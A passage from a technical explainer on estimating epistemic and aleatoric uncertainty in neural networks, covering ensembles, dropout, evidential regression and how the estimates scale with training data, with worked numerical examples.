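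In variational methods, the network learns a distribution for each weight, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, instead of a single value. Training balances the fit to the data against how far the learned distributions are from a prior. The forecaster then draws T complete sets of weights. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, note that the chosen family of distributions limits what such a method can represent.

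The straight line shows how severe this limit can be. If the ten inputs in the earlier example run from 9 to 11 instead of from −1 to 1, with noise variance still 1, the exact epistemic variance is still 0.1 in the middle of the data and 2.8 three units away, at x = 13. Suppose two independent Gaussians, one for the intercept and one for the slope, approximate the posterior. The standard fitting criterion gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known, which is 1/10 for the intercept and about 1/1,003 for the slope. The line's height then has variance 0.20 at x = 10, twice the correct value, and 0.27 at x = 13, a tenth of the correct value. These errors arise because independent Gaussians can't represent the negative correlation between slope and intercept.

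In a deep ensemble, the modeller trains T networks on all N cases, each from different random initial weights and usually with the cases in a different order. The networks learn different curves because many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. A straight line has only one least-squares fit, so every start would lead to the same line and the spread between the fits would be zero, even with only ten cases.

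A bootstrap ensemble trains each network on N cases drawn at random, with replacement, from the original N, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The spread of the networks' predictions approximates how much the predictions would vary if the modeller could collect the data again. For the simplest model, a plain average of ten outcomes with noise variance 1, the exact epistemic variance is 0.1, and the bootstrap gives 0.09 on average. The drawback is that each network sees only about 63% of the distinct cases when N is large. In practice the networks usually start from different random weights too, so the spread combines both effects.

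| Procedure | What differs between the curves | Networks to train | Runs per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off | 1 | T |
| Variational weights | Weights drawn from a learned distribution | 1 | T |
| Deep ensemble | Random starting weights | T | T |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Resampled training data | T | T |

The estimate of the epistemic part is unreliable when T is small. If the curves' heights at x follow a Gaussian, the estimate of their variance has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(T − 1)), about 71% for five curves and 20% for 50. The aleatoric part is an average and is usually more stable. In an ensemble, raising T from five to 50 requires training 45 more networks.

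### Evidential regression: four outputs from one network

Deep evidential regression avoids repeated runs altogether. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a single network to output a whole distribution over the unknown mean and noise variance at x. The network has four outputs: γ, ν, α and β. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent in the β-weighted loss.) They define the distribution in two steps:

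- the noise variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β;
- given σ², the mean μ follows a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν.

The prediction and the two parts then follow from simple formulas:

prediction = γ

aleatoric part = β / (α − 1)

epistemic part = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν, just as the average of N outcomes has variance σ²/N. Amini and colleagues therefore interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations". If a network outputs ν = 20 at some input, the epistemic variance it outputs there is the same as the variance of an average of 20 outcomes observed at that input.

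To train the network, Amini and colleagues average the Gaussian likelihood over all values of μ and σ². The result is a Student's t-distribution for y, centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss is the negative log-likelihood of this distribution plus a regulariser, an extra term that discourages certain solutions:

λ |y − γ| (2ν + α).

The regulariser penalises the network for outputting a large number of virtual observations where its prediction is far off. The modeller chooses the strength of this penalty, λ. Amini and colleagues report that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that a high λ inflates the uncertainty estimates.

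The method was tested on the curve x³ with added noise, using training inputs between −4 and 4. Its epistemic uncertainty grew outside this range, as it should. On nine benchmark data sets, a prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for dropout with five forward passes or an ensemble of five networks. The method's log-likelihood on test data was best or statistically tied for best on all nine.

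### Why the likelihood cannot separate the parts

A Student's t-distribution has three parameters: its centre, its width and its degrees of freedom. The evidential network has four outputs, so different outputs can produce exactly the same distribution for y. The degrees of freedom determine α, and the width then determines the product β(1 + ν)/ν, but not ν or β separately. Suppose α = 3 and this product is 12. All of the following outputs then have the same likelihood, whatever the data:

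| ν | β | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The data can determine the total variance of 6 but not how much of it is epistemic. Every row of the table would get the same log-likelihood on test data, so a good benchmark result is evidence for the estimated total but not for how it is split.

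Gurevich and Stuke (2019) had already argued that one of the four outputs was redundant. Their network had the same outputs but no evidence regulariser, and they interpreted it as estimating only aleatoric uncertainty. By their argument, only the regulariser can determine which row the method of Amini and colleagues learns. In *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert and Lavin (2021) work out which row gives the lowest loss. The regulariser shrinks as ν falls, and β can always adjust to keep the likelihood the same, so the loss is lowest as ν approaches zero. In the table, this would move the entire variance of 6 into the epistemic part, however many cases the network had been trained on.

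Real training runs do not get that far. Meinert and colleagues repeated the x³ experiment 50 times with 1,000 cases each to find out what the network learns instead. Early in training, errors are large and the regulariser lowers ν quickly. As the fit improves, this effect weakens. The final ν therefore depends mainly on how large the errors were in the first rounds of training, so the epistemic part reflects how quickly the network learned each region. This speed may well be related to the amount of data, which would explain why the results look sensible.

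However, the network got the sizes of the two parts wrong. The noise standard deviation was 3 everywhere, but the aleatoric part corresponded to a standard deviation of at most about 0.7. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the network had attributed most of the noise to epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues propose using the width to estimate the noise and 1/√ν as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that this does not solve the underlying problem.

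Meinert and Lavin instead suggest fixing the ratio between ν and 2α, where 2α is the number of virtual observations behind the variance estimate. This removes the surplus output and makes the regulariser unnecessary. But the modeller has to choose the ratio, so the overall scale of the two parts remains unknown.

The problem extends beyond regression. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studies networks that predict a distribution over class probabilities. A common loss for such networks averages the ordinary loss over the predicted distribution, and a network can always do at least as well by putting all its weight on a single probability. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, this loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the chance of heads is 0.7, and the same holds for 700 of 1,000. Bengs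 and colleagues say this happens because nobody observes the "true" epistemic uncertainty, so data can correct a wrong probability but not a wrong estimate of that uncertainty.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets from a known process, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the predictions as a reference. For yes-or-no outcomes, with 100 to 1,000 training cases, the evidential networks' spread differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing the strength of the regulariser did not remove the difference. Their regression simulations supported the same conclusions.

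Jürgens and colleagues also prove that a common kind of regulariser, which pulls the predicted distribution towards a fixed one, sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training cases. The regulariser's strength λ determines the size of this budget. The proof does not directly cover the different regulariser that Amini and colleagues use, but the analysis by Meinert and colleagues suggests a similar conclusion.

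### What evidential estimates are still good for

Many uses of epistemic uncertainty need only a ranking. For example, a system that passes its least certain forecasts to a human can still select the right ones if every uncertainty estimate is ten times too large. Meinert and colleagues consider evidential regression "still highly valuable" for this purpose. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential methods probably do well at detecting inputs unlike the training data because the task requires only relative values.

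Later papers have adopted this more modest interpretation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks in search results, accepts that its training does not converge on the right distribution. It relies on early stopping and a regulariser that favours spread-out distributions to get a useful proxy. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on reconstructing CT scans, also calls evidential outputs useful heuristics. But it uses the epistemic part to set how strongly prior knowledge influences the image, so the size of the number may matter as well as the ranking.

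Rankings can also fail. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the gradient shrinks to zero when the network predicts very high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from those cases. It proposes an extra regulariser to prevent this. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) found that, on an image classification task, the evidential estimate of epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose when the training set grew.

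### Training on two outcomes per input

With one outcome per input, any separation of noise from model error relies on assumptions. Meinert and colleagues point out that a single deviation from the curve cannot be divided into the two parts without assuming some smoothness and prior knowledge of at least one of them. Two independent outcomes at the same input provide information that a single one cannot. Write h for the unknown height of the true curve at x. The outcomes are then

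y₁ = h + ε₁ and y₂ = h + ε₂.

The two outcomes share h, but their noise terms are independent. Given the information available to the model, the covariance of the outcomes is therefore the variance of h, which is the epistemic part.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method for regression, extending earlier work on classification by Johnson and colleagues. Each training case has an input x and two independently measured outcomes, y₁ and y₂. The network learns to predict y₁ from x, and then y₂ from x and y₁. If the network has learned the true distribution at x, y₁ should not change its prediction of y₂, because the noise in the two measurements is independent. If it is still uncertain about the curve's height, y₁ should change that prediction.

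The proof by Foglia and colleagues uses groups of inputs that receive the same forecast, instead of a posterior. Suppose a network makes the same forecast for two equally common inputs, A and B. The true mean is 4 at A and 6 at B, and the noise variance is 1 at both. A network is calibrated if each forecast matches the distribution of outcomes over all the inputs that receive it. If this network is calibrated, it predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 2. One unit of this variance is noise, and the other comes from giving A and B the same forecast even though their means differ.

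- With pairs of independent outcomes, the average of y₁y₂ is (4² + 6²) / 2 = 26. Subtracting 5² leaves a covariance of 1, which is the epistemic part.
- With single outcomes, the modeller can only use the same outcome twice. The average of y² is (17 + 37) / 2 = 27, and subtracting 25 leaves 2, the total variance.

Single outcomes cannot separate the two parts, because another process could produce the same data. If A and B had identical distributions, each an equal mixture of the two bell curves, single outcomes would look the same as before, but all of the variance would be noise. Pairs would differ, because the covariance between the two outcomes in a pair would be zero.

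To make a forecast, the modeller draws M values yₘ from the network's first prediction, feeds each one back as an input, and calculates

covariance ≈ (1/M) Σ yₘ μ(x | yₘ) − μ(x)².

Here μ(x | yₘ) is the network's revised mean after it receives yₘ. The more the revised mean follows yₘ, the larger the epistemic part. This method needs one trained network, and the modeller can run all M revisions at once.

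Foglia and colleagues tested the method on the curve x sin x, with 1,000 pairs of outcomes at inputs between −6 and 6. The noise standard deviation was 1.5 exp(−x²/2), which peaks at x = 0 and almost vanishes at the edges. They used the β-weighted loss with β = 0.5. The aleatoric part correctly peaked around zero, and the covariance was large only outside the training range. When they trained the same network on single outcomes, the covariance also peaked at zero, like the noise, as expected from their theorem. When they trained on pairs, varying the noise standard deviation from exp(−x²/2) to 3 exp(−x²/2) did not affect the epistemic part.

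The result is more convincing inside the training range than outside it. The proof assumes a calibrated network, and Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing for inputs unlike the training data. They argue that a large covariance is still a warning sign for such inputs, because independent measurements cannot produce one.

They also applied the method to wind-tunnel measurements of the forces on a wing. Training used four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second, and testing used 4.7. The average covariance was about 13 times as high at the new speed, while the share of variance that the model explained fell from 99% to 83%. In the drone noise data, leaving two-bladed propellers out of training raised the covariance by 139%. Two was the lowest blade count in the data. Leaving out three-bladed propellers, whose blade count lies between others in the training set,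 raised it by 49%.

In all of these experiments, the two outcomes must be independent given the input. If a slow change in the airflow affected both measurements, the method would count the shared part as epistemic, although more data might never remove it. Repeating measurements also leaves fewer for new inputs, since 1,000 pairs require as many measurements as 2,000 different inputs measured once. Laboratories often repeat experiments anyway, but a wind-power forecaster cannot rerun an hour of weather and would have to treat two similar hours as if their inputs were the same.

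## How the estimate of model uncertainty changes as data accumulate

For a straight line fitted to N points with a known noise variance of 1, the exact epistemic variance at the training inputs averages 2/N. Neural networks have no such formula. Whether their estimate falls as N grows, and how fast, depends on how the modeller generates the curves whose spread gives the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout is the hardest case because its spread depends on a dropout rate that the modeller usually chooses before training.

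### A spread that ignores the number of cases

The variance of a network's predictions under dropout can stay the same as training data accumulate. One example is a network with a single weight w that predicts wx and is trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 on cases that follow y = 2x plus noise. When dropout switches the weight off, the prediction is 0 whatever w is, so only the other training steps affect w, and they bring it to about 2. If dropout stays on during prediction, the network's output at x = 1 is about 2 in 80% of runs and 0 in the other 20%. The mean is about 1.6 and the variance about 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64, whether the network was trained on ten cases or ten million. If all the inputs were 1 and the noise variance were also 1, the exact epistemic variance after N cases would be 1/N.

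*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) credits this objection to Ian Osband, who argued in a 2016 workshop note that the dropout posterior does not concentrate as data arrive. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct Osband's calculation and extend it to a prediction that is the sum of K weights. If the average outcome is ȳ and the dropout rate is p, the trained network's spread has variance

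K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

With ȳ = 2 and p = 0.2, this gives:

| Weights K | Mean prediction | Variance of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.0010 |

The formula contains the number of weights where one would expect the number of cases. With 100 weights the variance is 0.010, which is correct only for 100 cases. The variance also grows with the square of the average outcome. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin would change an average of 20 to 293 and multiply the variance by about 215, although the data would be equally informative.

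Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 outcomes that averaged 10, using a noise standard deviation of 1 in one data set and 10 in the other. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050 for both, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076. The exact epistemic variances, 0.0003 and 0.03, differ by a factor of 100, so the dropout variances differed much less than they should have. Their experiments varied the noise and the dropout rate but not N, so the claim that N has no effect rests on the formula. A larger network with a constant term in its last layer, trained on a flat relationship, set all its weights to zero and the constant to the average, and the dropout variance vanished.

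*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a more general argument. Copying every training case doubles the data set but leaves the average loss unchanged for every choice of weights, so the best weights and the dropout spread also stay the same. This holds for any network and any loss with a fixed penalty on the weights. Osband and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat contrived", since real data sets do not grow by copying.

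Shrinking the weight penalty as the number of training cases, N, grows does not make the dropout estimate of epistemic variance fall. The loss that Kendall and Gal use includes a weight penalty proportional to 1/N. In the one-weight model, with all inputs at 1, unit noise variance and an average outcome of 2, this loss is lowest at w = 2N/(N + 1). The variance of the dropout predictions is then 0.16 for one case, 0.53 for ten and close to 0.64 for a thousand. It rises because the penalty reduces the weight less as N grows. The exact epistemic variance under the matching prior falls from 0.5 to 0.09 to 0.001.

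### Learning the dropout rate

The obvious remedy is to lower the rate as data accumulate. The modeller could try several rates and keep the one with the best likelihood on held-out cases, but this means training the network many times. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead adjust the rate during training, along with the weights. Their loss has the form

average misfit per case + (1/N) × (weight penalty − K H(p)),

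where K is the number of units that dropout can switch off and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the on-off switch. The entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate up towards one half. The misfit pulls it down towards zero, because switching off units makes predictions worse. The pull towards one half weakens as 1/N and strengthens with K, so large networks keep high rates for longer.

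An on/off switch has no gradient with respect to p, so Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth random quantity that is almost always near 0 or 1. They draw this quantity from the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

Applying their loss to the model with K weights shows how far the remedy goes. With K = 100, an average outcome of 2 and a noise variance of 1, minimising over the weights and the rate gives:

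| N | Learned rate | Variance of the spread | Exact epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.0037 | 0.0001 |

When the rate is learned, the spread does fall as data accumulate, contrary to the objection that it cannot, but it falls at the wrong speed. It is too small at ten cases and 37 times too large at 10,000. At 50,000 cases the learned rate drops to about 0.00005 and the variance to roughly a tenth of the exact value, so the network goes from overstating its uncertainty to understating it. Osband and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, with no guarantee about how quickly it converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

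### A large network on a straight-line problem

Gal and colleagues tested the method on the running example for the exact formulas, y = 2x + 8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They generated data sets of 10 to 10,000 points and trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, about 2.1 million weights. The network learned its dropout rates and estimated the noise at each input. The researchers measured the epistemic spread on test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs and averaged the results over three runs.

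As the data set grew, the epistemic standard deviation fell, the estimated noise approached its true value of 1, and the total became roughly constant. The learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. This was an early demonstration that both textbook expectations can hold for a neural network on a problem with known noise.

The network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not have been the right size. If the true function is known to be a line, the exact standard deviation is √(2/N), or 0.45 at ten points and 0.014 at 10,000. The network is not restricted to lines and can represent curves that bend between the points, so its standard deviation should be larger. Even a cubic, which has four weights instead of two, has a typical standard deviation of 0.63 at ten points and 0.020 at 10,000. The line's values are therefore a lower limit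 for the network. The correct values for a network of this size depend on its prior and have no simple formula.

The learned dropout rates suggest that the spread was still well above that limit at 10,000 points. Suppose a prediction lies 2 above the network's constant term. The spread is smallest when the 1,024 units of the last layer contribute equally to the prediction, and even then it is 0.03 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.05 at a rate of 0.4, two to four times the line's value.

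Dropout on the input would matter much more. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves a lower bound on the spread of predictions for networks of any depth that drop their inputs at rate p. In a fraction p of the runs the network receives no input, so it makes the same prediction everywhere. If the average predictions at two inputs differ, the spread must therefore be large at one or both of them. For a line of slope 2 and a rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is at least 0.63 at one of the ends of the interval from −1 to 1, whereas the exact value there is 0.02 at N = 10,000. Gal and colleagues found that the rate in the first layer went to essentially zero on real benchmark data, but it did not in the straight-line experiment.

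The rates also fell on images of handwritten digits, where those in the first two layers converged to zero as the training set grew. Wider networks kept higher rates in the later layers. In a simulated control task, a program tried to balance a pendulum on a cart while a network learned the cart's physics from each attempt. Earlier work had fixed the rate at 0.1. With a learned rate, the network's epistemic uncertainty about the cart and the pendulum fell from one attempt to the next.

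### Depth from photographs: a fall at a fixed rate

The best-known measurement of both parts at several training sizes used a fixed rate. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph, with a dropout rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image) and 50 runs per forecast. The training data were a quarter, half or all of the 400 training photographs in Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes with distances measured by laser. They tested on 134 other Make3D photographs, and also on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. The variances are averages over all test pixels:

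| Training photographs | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric, Make3D | Epistemic, Make3D | Aleatoric, NYUv2 | Epistemic, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| 200 | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 | – | – |
| 400 | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

On the outdoor test photographs, aleatoric uncertainty stayed within about 4% of its starting value as the training set grew, while epistemic uncertainty fell by almost two thirds. At the same training size, epistemic uncertainty was roughly twice as large indoors as outdoors.

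If the variance is proportional to N^(−a), using four times as many photographs divides it by 4^a. Here the variance fell by a factor of 2.78, so a = log 2.78 / log 4 ≈ 0.74. If it had been proportional to 1/N, the final variance would have been 1.93 instead of 2.78. The exponent was 0.82 for the first doubling and 0.66 for the second, but three points are too few to tell whether the decline is slowing or the difference is due to chance.

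At first sight this contradicts the argument against fixed rates. The argument, though, concerns copies of old cases, and the new photographs were different from the old ones. For any training case, averaging the squared error over the dropout masks gives

average of (y − prediction)² = (y − mean prediction)² + variance of the predictions.

Training with dropout penalises spread in the predictions at the training inputs. A network can reduce the spread by sharing a prediction among more units. If 200 units contribute 0.025 each instead of 50 units contributing 0.1 each, the prediction is the same and the variance is a quarter as large. A network trained on 100 photographs may have achieved this only for scenes like those 100. With 400, more of the test scenes resemble something in the training set, and the spread on those scenes falls towards its level on the training photographs. This would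 explain why the spread falls at a fixed dropout rate, and implies that the fall would eventually stop, at a level that depends on the dropout rate and the width of the network.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. A forecast's variance should, on average, equal its squared error. With all 400 photographs, the average squared error was 3.87² ≈ 15.0, but the aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to 3.3. Kendall and Gal used a loss based on a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so their aleatoric figure may not strictly be a variance. Even doubling it would leave most of the gap, assuming the variances are in the same units as the squared errors.

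In the same comparison on a classification task, labelling the pixels of street scenes, the epistemic measure fell from 1.96 to 1.36 thousandths as the training set quadrupled, a decay exponent of only 0.26 in training set size. On indoor scenes it rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8 thousandths.

### Why flexible models learn more slowly than 1/N

Approximation errors are one reason for an exponent below 1. There is another that would apply even to a perfect calculation, and a local average shows it most simply. To estimate the curve's height at a point x, average the outcomes of all training cases whose inputs lie within a distance h of x. With one input and N cases spread evenly between −1 and 1, about Nh cases fall in this window. The average has two sources of error:

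- The noise in the outcomes contributes a variance of σ²/(Nh), which falls as the window widens.
- The curve bends within the window, so the average of its heights differs from its height at x. This gap is the bias. If the curve is smooth, the slopes on the two sides cancel and the bias is proportional to h², so its square grows as h⁴.

For the curve y = x² at x = 0 with σ² = 1, the average of x² over the window is h²/3, so the expected squared error is 1/(Nh) + h⁴/9. This error is lowest when h⁵ = 9/(4N).

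| N | Best h | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.0214 | 0.0053 | 0.0267 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00054 | 0.00013 | 0.00067 |

With a hundred times as many cases, the error falls by a factor of 40 instead of 100, because some of the new data goes into narrowing the window, which reduces the bias, and only the rest averages away the noise. If h were kept at 0.47, the variance would fall exactly as 1/N, but the squared bias would stay at 0.0053, and the forecaster would become more and more certain of a slightly wrong height.

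With d inputs, the window is a d-dimensional block containing a number of cases proportional to N hᵈ. The variance is then proportional to 1/(N hᵈ), and the squared bias is still proportional to h⁴. Balancing the two gives h proportional to N^(−1/(4+d)) and a total error proportional to N^(−4/(4+d)).

| Inputs d | Exponent 4/(4 + d) | Ten times the data divides the error by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
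| 2 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

The rule applies to curves that are smooth and otherwise unrestricted. If the modeller knows more, for instance that the curve is a line or that only two of the twenty inputs matter, the error can fall faster. If d were the number of pixels in a photograph, the exponent would be practically zero, and Kendall and Gal's network would have learned almost nothing from its additional photographs. Their exponent of 0.74 corresponds to a d of about 1.4, so either the network exploits a lot of structure in the images or its dropout spread does not track the error of its predictions. Rosso and colleagues cite theoretical work that ties such exponents to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of directions in which the inputs actually vary.

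### Power laws across methods

Rosso and colleagues asked whether the epistemic estimates of neural networks follow a power law N^(−a) in general. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five and ten networks, variational methods and posterior sampling methods. The networks included several standard image classifiers and a small language model trained on arithmetic. For most of the image experiments, they trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, plotted the average uncertainty on a fixed test set against N on log-log axes, and fitted a straight line.

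Most of the plots of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were close to straight. The exponents depended on the architecture, dropout rate and training schedule, and Rosso and colleagues write that these exponents "vary unpredictably with design choices". In one comparison, the same network gave very different curves depending on how long it was trained and whether the step size was reduced during training. On the arithmetic task, clear power laws appeared only after very long training.

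Four training sizes spanning a factor of four are weak evidence for a power law, since many other curves look similar over so short a range. A better test in the same study used a small two-class problem with training sets of 100 to a million cases and a slow but accurate method of sampling the posterior. The epistemic measure followed a power law over the whole range, while the aleatoric measure levelled off. A modeller could therefore fit the power law on a few thousand cases and predict the epistemic uncertainty at a million.

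Almost all of these networks are classifiers, so the fitted exponents may not apply to regression. A classifier converts its raw output into a probability π, and the variance of π is approximately the variance of the raw output multiplied by [π(1 − π)]². This factor is 0.0625 at π = 0.5 and 0.0001 at π = 0.99. If a classifier becomes more confident as it sees more data, its epistemic uncertainty will therefore drop sharply even if the spread of its raw outputs stays the same. A regression network's raw output is its prediction, so this effect does not reduce the spread of its predictions.

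The theoretical part of the study does apply. It derives the 1/N law given earlier for linear regression. It also covers the linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the trained network with its first-order expansion in the weights. This expansion is a weighted sum of fixed functions, each the gradient of the output with respect to one weight, so the exact formulas for linear models hold. In the experiments, the epistemic variance of the raw outputs approached the 1/N law under every prior once the data outweighed the prior. The exception is an input whose gradient is orthogonal to those of all the training cases, for which the variance stays at its prior value.

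For regression itself, recent evidence comes from TabPFN, a network that its developers trained in advance on a huge number of artificial data sets. It reads a new training set as part of its input and predicts without further training. It has no explicit posterior, so Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate its epistemic variance from how much its forecast moves as the cases arrive one at a time. If Δₖ is the change after the kth case, the estimate is

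(1/N²) Σ k² Δₖ².

Model uncertainty can be estimated from how much each new outcome changes the prediction. When the prediction is a plain average of N outcomes with noise variance σ², the kth outcome changes it by that outcome's distance from the previous average, divided by k. Multiplying the change by k recovers the distance, whose square is about σ² on average, so the squared distances sum to about Nσ². Dividing the sum by N² gives about σ²/N, which is the exact variance of the average.

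Fortini and colleagues applied it to artificial problems with ten inputs and computed bands that should contain the true value of a predicted probability 95% of the time. On a linear problem the average width of the bands was 0.39 with 200 cases, 0.30 with 500 and 0.25 with 1,000. They describe this as consistent with the 1/√N law for widths, but under that law a width of 0.39 at 200 cases would shrink to 0.17 at 1,000. At that size the bands contained the true value in practically every case, so they were too wide. On a problem with count data the width grew from 0.07 to 0.10, which corrected the first bands, since those were too narrow and contained the true value only 87% of the time.

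### When ensembles become too certain

The spread of a deep ensemble comes from the random starting weights, and how it shrinks depends little on noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyses this for a linear model with 60 weights and 20 training cases. Training moves the weights only in directions that the training cases constrain and leaves the other directions at their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble at an input is therefore α² times the squared length of the part of the input outside the span of the training cases, where α is the scale of the starting weights. In an experiment with ensembles of 256 models, the ensemble variance matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%. It agreed with the true epistemic variance only where α equalled the scale of the prior.

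The formula also predicts that, with randomly chosen inputs, 20 cases leave two thirds of the squared length unconstrained on average, and 40 cases leave one third. With 60 or more cases, none of it is unconstrained and all the models agree exactly, although noise in the outcomes still makes the fitted weights uncertain. A bootstrap ensemble would show some of that uncertainty, because its members train on different samples of the cases.

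Disagreement among the members of an ensemble does not reflect errors that they all share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the epistemic error this leaves out. In all five model families tested, disagreement shrank with scale, but the share of the epistemic error it captured generally grew. Disagreement may therefore be a more complete measure of epistemic error for large networks than for small ones, at least in language models.

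*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses image data with known true class probabilities, so it can directly measure how far a model's predictions are from them. This distance fell as a power of the training set size N even where the total loss had levelled off. In regression, the counterpart would be a total squared error that has nearly reached the noise variance σ² while the error of the fitted curve keeps falling.

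### Estimates that rise with N

Most studies find that the epistemic estimate falls as training data are added. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a regression study that reconstructs how a structure deforms, the epistemic uncertainty grew as training cases were removed but kept its spatial pattern. In *JUCAL*, the estimate fell on all six classification data sets for ensembles of up to 50 models and on five of the six for ensembles of up to five. The exceptions have several causes.

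Rosso and colleagues found that estimated model uncertainty rose with more data when they combined dropout at a fixed rate of 0.5 with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. They suggest that more data makes the loss more sharply curved, so the method moves to broad, flat regions that contain a greater variety of functions, but they did not test this intuition. The fixed dropout rate helps explain why nothing stopped the rise, since the rate could not fall to compensate.

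The same study found completely flat curves for a language model that had been trained on a massive body of text and was then given a small additional data set. The relevant N was probably the size of the original text, and the additional cases added little to it.

Evidential networks are another exception. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods on artificial two-class problems and found that, as N grew, average uncertainty on test data rose for evidential deep learning but fell or stayed level for every other method. This fits the finding that the data do not determine the epistemic output of these networks.

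A rise in estimated epistemic uncertainty can also be correct. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* considers a learner with two candidate length scales, which are assumptions about how quickly the curve can change. At inputs moderately far from the data, the true epistemic uncertainty rose over about the first 12 cases and then fell. The first cases caused the two length scales to give different predictions at these inputs, and only later cases showed which length scale was right.

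The choice of method matters a great deal when there are few training examples. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, compared dropout, ensembles, variational weights and several other methods on image classification with 1 to 5,000 examples per class. All of them became more confident as the training set grew, but with small training sets most gave badly calibrated probabilities on test images, and no method was best throughout. In a small regression example with 25 to 200 noisy points from a sine curve, the ensemble fitted poorly below 100 points and dropout fitted more closely. But the ensemble's uncertainty was large where its fit was poor, which would have given a user some warning.

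## Why the estimate of noise also depends on the amount of data

A variance head is trained on squared errors around the network's own fitted mean, which depends on the training set. With few training cases, the noise estimate can therefore be several times too large or close to zero.

### How error in the curve turns into noise

Fix an input x. Let f be the true height of the curve there, m the height of the fitted curve, and v the variance that the head predicts. A new outcome is y = f + ε, so its distance from the fitted curve is

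y − m = ε + (f − m).

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

average of (y − m)² = σ² + (f − m)²,

because the cross term 2(f − m)ε averages to zero. The Gaussian loss, averaged in the same way, is

(σ² + (f − m)²) / (2v) + ½ log v,

and its derivative with respect to v is zero at

v = σ² + (f − m)².

The variance head therefore learns the noise variance plus the squared error of the fitted curve. If the noise variance is 1 and the curve is 2 too low, the head learns a variance of 1 + 2² = 5.

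Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive the same result in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) repeat it in *Position*, which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, but their version appears to contain a mistake. The main text gives the expected variance as the average of (y − m)² plus σ². If y is the observed outcome, this formula includes the noise twice, so a perfect curve would give an estimate of 2 when the noise variance is 1. The mistake probably comes from a change of notation, since Zhang and colleagues write y for the noise-free value. The appendix of *Position* has the correct formula.

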